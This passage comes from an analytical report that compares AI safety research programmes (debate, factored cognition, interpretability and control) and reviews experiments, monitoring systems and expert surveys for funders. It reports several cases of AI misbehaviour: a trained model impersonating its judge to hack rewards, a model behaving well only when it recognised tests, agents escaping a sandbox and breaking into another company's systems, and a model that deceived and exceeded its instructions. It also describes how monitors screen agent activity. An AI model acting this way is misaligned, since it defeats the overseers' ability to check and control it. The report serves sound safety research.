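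The improvement is real but modest, since random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the rise was not statistically significant. Groups of judges did better, and weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. A developer who plans to replace human judges with models therefore can't assume that a gain measured with human judges will carry over to them.

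In all these studies, the debaters are only moderately stronger than the judge. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as that gap widens. According to Elasky and colleagues, the study covers four games, including debate and a test of finding hidden flaws in code, and measures the gap in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at the same gap, but all the rates fell as the system being overseen grew stronger. Engels and colleagues were interested in nested oversight, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. Errors can accumulate along this chain, as they do in factored cognition. Results from judges slightly weaker than the debaters are therefore a poor guide to systems far beyond human ability.

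### Training models by debate

The case for debate depends on what happens when developers train models with it, and until recently there was little evidence on this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that probably comes closest to training a frontier model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, well short of Google's strongest in 2026, on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Flash Lite, was the judge and supplied the reward. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the trained model also learned to write critiques, and received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution.

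Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 without, compared with 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points because on tasks without an answer key, which debate is meant for, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training in time.

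The debates were less encouraging. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so they capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. The cap also makes it harder for a critic to explain a subtle error. The researchers expect critics to fool the judge unless developers add such restrictions. With a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations, but letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. This suggests that rebuttals may help more during training than Elasky and colleagues found they did afterwards.

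Other researchers have had worse results. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics and saw accuracy rise, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They suspect that the task was too easy for the starting model. Another possible explanation is that success depends on careful tuning, which would be a problem for developers who have no answer key to tune against.

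### What the safety case still lacks

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, written at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, shows how far these results are from an argument that a system is safe. Several of its steps still lack proof or good evidence:

- **Training finds the right equilibrium.** The existing proofs of efficient convergence cover much simpler games than training a language model. Kenton and colleagues saw both players settle down without cycling, but that does not rule out exploration hacking.
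- **Step-by-step argument leads to the truth.** Researchers may know only from experience which project is promising, and be unable to argue it in steps. A debater might also use a word in one sense in one branch and in another sense elsewhere. Questioning a saved copy would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that safeguard.
- **Judges have no large shared biases.** Random mistakes should cancel out during training, whereas a bias teaches the debaters to exploit it.
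- **Real research questions have stable arguments.** Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence on this point blank, and the proof of 2025 assumes stability without showing how common it is.
- **Serious harm takes several bad actions.** If an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and one in 1,000 is bad, the chance of five or more bad ones is about 0.4 per cent, but only if they occur independently. A developer would have to show that sabotage needs that many, and that the agent can't spread it over several runs.

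*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that AI alignment researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify a finished system, while engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, a developer could fill every gap in the debate sketch and still fall short of what a safety engineer would expect.

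### The next experiment for a given sum

Debate has the clearer next experiment because the theory makes a prediction, and a modest study could test it. Researchers could prepare questions with known answers and write two kinds of argument for them, some resting on many independent pieces of evidence and others on long chains with one hidden flaw. They would then compare ordinary recursive debate, prover-estimator debate and a single critique. If the theory is right, ordinary debate will accept many of the flawed chains. Prover-estimator debate should reject them, along with some sound chains, and the number of sound chains rejected would show how much usefulness the method gives up.

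Testing debate on deep arguments would take about 15,000 human judgements, plus the cost of running the debaters. This assumes 325 debates for each of the six combinations of method and argument, and the same seven or eight judgements per step. The shallow test of factored cognition needs 12,500 judgements and the deep one 370,000. Debate needs far fewer than the deep test because people judge only the last question in a debate, however deep the argument goes.

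A poor result would be harder to interpret, since either the method or the debaters could be at fault. Researchers could narrow down the cause by first checking whether the debating model can recognise the flawed arguments as flawed. Whether debate training works on tasks without checkable answers is a larger question, and Kenton and colleagues call it the most critical. Testing this needs a developer's models and computing power, which few outside funders could pay for.

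## Tractability of interpretability and control research

Experiments on factored cognition and debate usually need people to judge arguments. Many interpretability experiments don't, because researchers can compare a tool's output with labels they already have. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind scaled back its work on one of the field's most popular methods, partly because of an experiment of this kind.

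### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Researchers collect examples with and without the property, record the activations that each example produces, and fit a weight w to every number x in the activation. For new text, a linear probe computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and a high score means that the property is probably present. Probes are cheap to train and run, but researchers have to know what they are looking for and have correctly labelled examples of it.

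Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons take part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the f's equal to zero.

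Training penalises both the approximation's error and the number of terms in it. Researchers hope each dictionary entry, called a latent or feature, will then match one concept a person can recognise. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei reports that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

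### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained detectors on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model, using 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with a jailbreak, wording designed to get past a model's refusals. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included new jailbreaks and harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as listing synonyms for the words in a dangerous request. They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on the new prompts, because a detector that uses only a few clear concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

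The results showed the opposite. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's output instead of the original activations, so the approximation had lost some of the relevant information.

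*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found much the same on a wider range of data. Smith and colleagues said that their own experiment alone would not have changed their plans. But other researchers had reported failures on other tasks, and the few successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

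Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One latent separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such patterns before the main test, which probably helped the linear probe too. Even for this kind of task, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods.

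Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's auditing exercise, objects that the experiment did not test the main claims for sparse autoencoders. He argues that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors, because there was never a strong reason to think that detectors with fewer concepts would work better on new data. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only as a classifier. A funder who defines interpretability more broadly, as predicting behaviour from internal computations, can give it full credit for the probe's excellent score, but one who agrees with Marks should give it less.

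Harmful requests are easy to collect and label, but Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where suitable labels are hard to get. For example, one model might tell people what it believes, and another what it expects them to believe. In the dam case, both would give the same answer wherever the reviewer already knows the truth, so the reviewer couldn't use labels to tell them apart.

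Marks and his colleagues used interpretability on a simpler problem of this type. They stopped a program from using gender to guess people's professions, without any labelled data that isolated gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the interpretability method will succeed on harder tasks. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

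### Auditing exercises

Anthropic tested its tools more directly with an auditing exercise. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find the flaw. According to Amodei, several succeeded, and some used interpretability productively.

The exercise is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appeared. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds passages with a related meaning, was a good alternative when applied to the model's training data. He concluded that tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than he had thought. The teams also knew there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether it is safe or the tools missed a problem.

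Anthropic's researchers had a clearer success with Claude Sonnet 4.5, shortly before its release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but that it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. The researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. Subtracting that direction while the model ran raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to about 8 per cent.

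Changing a model's activations can also cause odd behaviour by itself, so the 8 per cent may not be exact. Even so, a simple tool partly repaired ordinary tests that had stopped working. It required no sparse autoencoder and very little understanding of how the model recognised a test.

### Words that a model is ready to use

A newer tool may help auditors who don't know what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translate a model's activations into words that it is disposed to say, now or later. They call the tool the Jacobian lens and build it in three steps:

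1. They calculate how a small change to an activation in a middle layer would change the final layer, both at the same point in the text and at later points.
2. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix for each layer, and removes effects that are peculiar to a single text.
3. They multiply a new activation by the matrix and apply the model's usual last step, which turns numbers into a score for every word or word fragment. The highest scores form a short list that a person can read.

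The list can include ideas that never appear in the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". In alignment tests, it included "fake" and "fictional" when a model had recognised that it was being tested. Removing the corresponding representations sometimes exposed malicious behaviour, much as the subtraction did in Sonnet 4.5. An investigator in the dam case could look for similar words at page 212 without first collecting labelled examples of deception.

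However, the lens can show only concepts that match a single word or fragment, which leaves out most of the model's features, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. When researchers suppressed the features it can show, models could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The lens may therefore be better at revealing a deliberate plan than a bad habit. Investigators would also need to know how often words such as "trick" appear in the lens's output for honest models, because a long report gives thousands of chances for a false alarm.

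Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to train a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the words reflect something that affects behaviour. But developers could also use such training to put reassuring words in the lens, which is a reason to be careful about treating them as proof of honesty.

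Outside researchers can check some of this work at modest cost. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, for instance, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Amodei and Nanda on reliability

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei urged companies, governments and academics to speed up interpretability research. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, but feared that extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thought partial progress would also help, since every advance makes problems easier to find.

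Neel Nanda, a founder of the field who works at Google DeepMind, is much less hopeful about a "brain scan" for AI systems. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda and colleagues give several technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the experiment can mislead them about what the disabled part did. Newer systems also reason at length and use outside tools, which makes their computation much more complicated.

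High reliability would be hard to demonstrate even if researchers achieved it. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than one deceptive case in 1,000, they would have to test it on about 3,000 deceptive cases without a single miss. In practice, they would get that many cases by training or prompting models to deceive, and a detector that catches staged deception may miss deception that arises on its own.

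The evidence so far favours Nanda on the brain scan. Amodei based his optimism mainly on the auditing exercise and on research into circuits, the groups of features that carry out the steps of a model's reasoning. But a simpler method also did well in the auditing exercise, and Anthropic had found only a few of the millions of circuits that he expected a model to contain. The work on Sonnet 4.5 and the Jacobian lens supports Amodei's more modest claim that partial progress is useful. Nanda accepts that claim too, so a funder can support applied interpretability without deciding who is right about the long run.

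### Applied tools and full reverse-engineering

A funder should estimate the tractability of full reverse-engineering separately from that of applied tools such as probes, because the two differ so much. Nanda and colleagues describe reverse-engineering as one of several bets. They think an additional researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on safety problems in current models, using the simplest methods that work.

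As an illustration with invented figures, suppose applied tools have a 60 per cent chance of success by the time total spending on them reaches ten times its current level, and full reverse-engineering has a 5 per cent chance by the time its total reaches 100 times its current level. Cotton-Barratt's formula defines tractability as the chance of success divided by the logarithm of the spending multiple, which makes applied tools 24 times as tractable. If the field has spent the same amount on each so far, the next dollar would be better spent on reverse-engineering only if its success were worth more than 24 times as much. Someone who expects full reverse-engineering to remove most of the danger from deceptive AI could believe that it is.

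A funder also has to consider who else would pay for the research. Developers have a direct use for probes that take little compute, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of its internal monitoring. A grant for better probes may therefore replace money a company would have spent anyway. Outside funders could add more by paying for independent tests of the probes, or for methods companies consider too speculative.

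### Developers' use of control measures

OpenAI's monitoring is also control research in everyday use. Developers have begun to adopt control, partly because of incidents with their own systems, whether or not it addresses the largest part of the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed software environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, while it strengthened its safeguards.

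On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the early guidelines:

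- Developers should use their strongest models to attack the sandboxes and fix the gaps they find.
- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- They should monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, whereas safety cases in the sense of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* concern deployment. Training is a sensible place to start after an incident in which agents caused harm before any release. But a developer could follow all of the guidelines without making a case for releasing the model.

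According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and was monitoring every internal deployment in which models use tools. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

Adoption is spreading beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan also includes control, and the chipmaker Nvidia has released an open-source platform for containing agents, as The Indian Express reports. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. He thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a huge improvement if developers actually followed them, but he isn't sure they would be enough.

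The law adds some pressure. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to Californian and European rules, and in some cases the framework covers the risk that models used inside the company will get around oversight.

### Costs and limits of control

OpenAI says the main drawback of its requirements is that they delay the release of new models. Some of that delay is due to alignment failures rather than control. According to a press report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions. Better containment would not have made the model ready for release.

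Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI limits by running less demanding checks first. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes screen most activity and pass suspicious cases to a reviewer model, along with a random 5 per cent of the activity they did not flag. Suppose the probes flag 2 per cent of a million actions. The reviewer then checks those 20,000 and another 49,000 chosen at random, or about 7 per cent of the total. The random checks use more than twice as much computing power as the flagged cases, but they let OpenAI estimate how often the probes miss something.

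OpenAI does not use the probes on frontier reinforcement learning or internal use of Codex, its coding agent, because this activity is sensitive, according to NDTV Profit. The reviewer model checks it at the end of every turn instead, so the probes do not lower the safety tax there. A research grant that made the probes reliable enough for this activity could lower the tax noticeably.

OpenAI has also published measurements of how quickly its monitoring detects incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the July incident through its new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a new incident in September, a model reached the internet through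 a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

The September result is better evidence than the replay, because the engineers already knew what had happened in July when they designed the new system. But in both cases the alert came after the escape. A delay of 18 minutes is acceptable if an agent needs hours to do serious damage, but a more capable agent might need much less time. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models, and it reassesses its combined protections at each stage of a model's development. Its monitors also depend on models continuing to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

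Control is therefore tractable in the sense that developers can adopt it quickly and measure some of its effects. This also makes outside grants for it less valuable, because a company whose model has just broken out of containment already has a strong reason to pay for better safeguards. It has less reason to pay outsiders to show that those safeguards don't work, so outside funders should probably fund independent testing instead.

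### Feedback speed in the four programmes

Fast feedback makes research more tractable because researchers who learn quickly that an idea has failed can try another sooner. Suppose one programme can test an idea every two weeks and another every six months, and each idea has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. Over a year, the fast programme has a 74 per cent chance of at least one success, and the slow one has about 10 per cent.

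All four programmes have something they can measure soon, and an important question that the measurement leaves open:

| Programme | Measurable now | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition | Whether judges with little context catch planted errors | Whether people can split real safety assessments well |
| Debate | Whether a weaker judge reaches a known answer | Whether debate training works without an answer key |
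| Interpretability | Whether a tool finds a labelled property or a planted goal | Whether it would find a goal that nobody planted |
| Control | Whether monitors catch recorded incidents and test attacks | Whether they would catch a much more capable system |

Experiments with human judges are the slowest. If each judgement takes five minutes, the 12,500 judgements in the shallow test of factored cognition would take about 1,040 hours, and the 15,000 in the debate test would take 1,250. Ought's participants worked about 150 hours a week in total in 2019. At that rate, these two tests would take seven and eight weeks, and the deep test of factored cognition, which needs 370,000 judgements, would take about four years. AI judges would be much faster, but researchers would first have to check that the AIs make the same decisions as people.

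Researchers can often run interpretability and control experiments without judges. Google DeepMind's comparison of detectors used fewer than 9,000 labelled prompts, and researchers can test a new detector on the same labelled data as soon as they have built it. Nanda and colleagues recommend limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for an objective test. Whenever OpenAI changes a monitor, it can test the new version on its records of the July incident. Debate experiments are almost as fast when a model is the judge and the questions have known answers, as in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

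### When the measure is wrong

Fast feedback can mislead a research programme, as work on sparse autoencoders shows. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on them and judged new designs by how accurately they approximated activations with a given number of latents. The scores improved, but in hindsight the team thought it had learned little about whether the method was useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that better approximation may not predict better performance on tasks people care about.

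The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. This reduces the risk of measuring the wrong thing but doesn't remove it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but notes that a proxy becomes less useful as a measure the harder researchers optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now", which would pass a test made of such statements but miss a model that lied strategically.

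A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and a funder who demanded a practical test within a few years might have turned both of them down. Nanda and colleagues reply that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that research with feedback progresses faster for the same effort. Their reply is convincing for most projects, but it doesn't show that every valuable line of research has steps that can be tested early. That leaves some room for hits-based grants to researchers with unusual ideas.

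The objection matters most when a funder compares programmes by speed alone. In the example of the fast and slow programmes, suppose success on the fast programme's test has only a 10 per cent chance of carrying over to dangerous systems, while success on the slow programme's test has a 90 per cent chance. The chance of a useful success within a year is then about 7 per cent for the fast programme and 9 per cent for the slow one, so the fast programme no longer has an advantage.

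Better tests would help interpretability and control more than faster ones. A funder could pay one group to plant hidden goals or design new kinds of attack, and to keep the details from the groups that build detectors and monitors. The first group should include some models with nothing wrong with them, so that auditors can't assume every model has a problem. It should also replace the test cases regularly, before anyone can build a tool that works only on them.

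## How specialists rate the programmes

Experiments on all four programmes leave important questions open, so a funder also has to rely on the judgement of people who know the research. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate many research areas, including most of those compared here. In a smaller exercise in 2022, six researchers compared nine grants, including one to Ought.

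### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien and several colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers to take a survey, many of whom were the first author of a paper chosen as an example of one of the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied, about one in ten. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, read a short description of each area, and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

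The statement on importance was that solving an area's core problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement. Six of those areas bear directly on the comparison:

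| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | 13 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 15 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 | 32 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 | 47 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |
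| Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 (8) | 10.07 | 63 |

Nobody rated factored cognition itself. The closest areas are iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, but both are ways of training models. A specialist could favour splitting up a safety assessment and still doubt that either training method would work.

O'Brien and colleagues also draw the boundaries of the other programmes differently from this report. They include monitoring with linear probes under control, although probes could equally count as interpretability. They list the monitoring of AI agents as a separate area but note that it overlaps with control. Agent monitoring ranks fourth, with a product of 19.70 from nine raters who largely agreed with each other. For a funder who counts monitoring as control, those nine ratings are better evidence than the four ratings of control itself.

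The interpretability area that specialists rank highest is mainly about testing whether interpretability methods are reliable. Developing ways to find features and circuits, which includes much of the work on sparse autoencoders, ranks 47 places lower. The specialists' average ratings agree with the experimental evidence that interpretability needs better tests more than it needs additional tools for finding features and circuits.

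### How much of the ranking could be chance

Debate scores 0.28 points higher than iterated amplification on tractability. With nine or ten raters each, a gap that small could easily be an accident of who replied. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical error from asking so few people, is

√(1/10 + 1/9) ≈ 0.46.

A standard deviation of 1 is a reasonable assumption. O'Brien and colleagues list the five areas with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. Debate and amplification are on neither list, so their variances, averaged over the two statements, lie between 0.47 and 1.81. Even a variance of 0.47 would give a standard error of about 0.31, still larger than the gap.

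This calculation assumes that different people rated debate and amplification, but mostly the same people probably rated both, because the two areas belong to one category. If people who rated debate highly also tended to rate amplification highly, the standard error of the gap is smaller than calculated here. But the correlation between the two ratings would have to be above about 0.9 for the gap to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

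Control's rank is even less secure. If one of its four raters had scored both statements one point lower, control would have ranked about 27th instead of 15th. A two-point drop on each would have put it 43rd, below debate.

Different people rated different categories, and some groups may have been more generous. O'Brien and colleagues asked everyone to rate their own field, partly in the hope that any bias towards it would be similar across fields. Comparing each area with the average for its category gives a rough check. Control is 3.6 points above the average product for robustness (13.4), while debate and amplification are 2.5 and 1.1 points above the average for scalable oversight (11.8). The order stays the same, but control's lead over debate shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.1. Some of the difference between the categories may be real, in which case this correction goes too far.

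An average can also hide a sharp disagreement. The seven ratings for the importance of feature and circuit analysis have a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of answers fit those figures:

- two 5s, three 4s and two 1s
- three 5s, one 4, two 2s and one 1

In both cases, four or five specialists thought the area was important, two or three thought it was not, and nobody was neutral, so the middling average matches nobody's view. By contrast, six of the seven people who rated the tractability of validating interpretability agreed that funding would bring progress, and the seventh was neutral.

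All these answers date from the first days of March 2025 or earlier, so they predate the debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A specialist who had seen that evidence might well give different ratings.

### What the two statements measure

Control and iterated amplification both have an importance rating of 4.00. Control ranks 32 places higher entirely because its tractability rating is 1.03 points above that of iterated amplification. That gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that $10 million would buy more progress in control than in iterated amplification over two years.

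O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year limit counts against slow research. They list amplification among nine areas that are important but harder to advance quickly, and suggest that such areas may suit funders with more money or more patience. Still, the limit may not be the main obstacle for factored cognition. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the judges for the deep test would cost about $1.5 million, and a workforce twice the size of Ought's in 2019 could finish it in two years. If specialists doubt that $10 million would achieve much, the reason may be that they doubt the method works or that the results would carry over to real safety research.

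The product has no separate term for neglectedness, unlike the ratings in the post that Hendrycks co-wrote. In that post, research on stopping models from seeking power gets the highest rating for neglectedness because only a handful of people were working on it.

This omission matters less than it seems to. Ten million dollars is a larger proportional increase for a field with less funding, so a specialist who judges what that sum would achieve is already judging tractability and neglectedness together, as the three-factor formula defines them. A funder who then divided the product by current spending would count neglectedness twice. However, O'Brien and colleagues gave respondents no budget figures, so the ratings reflect neglectedness only to the extent that respondents knew or correctly guessed each area's existing funding.

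Two other omissions are harder to correct. Respondents rated importance on the assumption that developers would use the solutions, which leaves the safety tax out of the comparison. This favours methods that work but cost too much to run, and factored cognition may be one of them. Agreement ratings are also a poor measure of how much an area would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks it would halve the risk and someone who thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth can both mark 4. The highest product in the ranking is less than five times the lowest, so the scale could not show the hundredfold differences that 80,000 Hours looks for before it trusts a ranking.

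O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths because they wanted it to be concrete and to make sense to experts from different backgrounds. This also biases the ratings, since a method that prevented only accidents on that scale, far short of human extinction, could deserve the top rating for importance. The bias probably favours control and monitoring, which can stop harmful actions by present systems, over debate and amplification, which are meant for more capable ones. Wentworth could accept that control prevents disasters of this size, and rate it highly, without changing his mind about superintelligence.

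### The recommendation to fund scalable oversight

In their executive summary, O'Brien and colleagues recommend "scalable oversight tools" to funders with up to $10 million and two years. IAPS's *Expert Survey* web page repeats the recommendation and lists these tools among areas with strong expert consensus.

The ranking does not support that advice if "scalable oversight" has its usual meaning. The survey's five areas in that category are debate, better ways of learning what people want, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and training on AI feedback. They rank 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th, and none is among the five areas with the strongest consensus.

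The recommendation probably refers to monitoring AI agents. O'Brien and colleagues describe that area as building "automated oversight and monitoring tools", and it has a high rank and a strong consensus. If so, the recommendation is well founded, but it supports control, and funders can't treat it as specialists' advice to pay for debate or factored cognition.

### Six researchers on Ought's grant

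Specialists rating a past grant can look at its results, which they often can't do when rating a research area. Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018 (*Ought — General Support (2018)*). In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare nine of the foundation's AI grants from that year, including this one. He chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about AI safety.

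The raters estimated how valuable each grant had turned out to be relative to the others, counting only what would not have happened without it. They gave each estimate as a range that they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the right answer. In one method, they compared pairs of grants directly. In the other, they sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.

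When the same person used both methods, the two ranges often did not overlap, which surprised Sempere. For Ought's grant, this happened with three of the five people who used both.

Ratings could conflict even when one rater used a single method. One rater judged a grant to GovAI, Oxford's research group on the politics of AI, to be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as a grant to Ought, and commented that GovAI was doing interesting work and Ought less so. The same rater thought that Open Philanthropy's fellowships for AI students were also worth 100 to 1,000 times as much as Ought's grant, and that GovAI's grant was worth 20 to 50 times as much as the fellowships. Multiplying those two ranges implies that GovAI's grant was 2,000 to 50,000 times as valuable as Ought's, which does not overlap with the rater's direct answer. The rater clearly had a low opinion of the Ought grant, but these ratings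 are too inconsistent to tell us how much less valuable they thought it was.

The raters then talked for an hour and gave new estimates, dividing about 100 points of value among the nine grants. This time their ranges mostly overlapped. For GovAI's grant, the ranges included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000, where negative numbers mean the grant did harm. The last range is so wide that other estimates could easily overlap with it. Sempere regarded the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy, since the raters may have learned from each other or merely deferred to the group. The briefing he gave them also contained some of his own opinions, which may have pulled their estimates together. He suggested asking a separate group to rate the grants independently, to help distinguish knowledge from social pressure.

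Even a reliable rating of this grant would be weak evidence about factored cognition as a programme. A grant to Ought could have had little value because the team chose the wrong experiments, or because another funder would have paid for the same work. Its results might also have been useful mainly as a warning. For example, Ought's finding that judges often failed to notice when evidence was missing can keep a later funder from paying for the same mistake, but a rater looking for successful research might give it no credit.

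### More raters or more explicit estimates

Asking more specialists would settle some comparisons but not others. A funder would need about 200 raters for each of debate and amplification to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.28 points between them at the 5 per cent significance level. About 100 would be enough if each person rated both and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues heard from only 53 people across all their areas, so a funder is unlikely to recruit that many specialists in oversight. The gap between control and amplification is much larger, and about 15 raters for each would be enough to test it. The same people should rate both areas, and some of the raters should be specialists who work on neither.

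For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step by which a grant is supposed to have its effect. He tried this for GovAI, using rough figures:

- a 12 per cent chance that AI with general, human-level abilities arrives before 2030
- a 30 per cent chance that someone builds it in Britain if it does
- a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind is the builder in that case
- a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the chance of a good outcome because of GovAI's work

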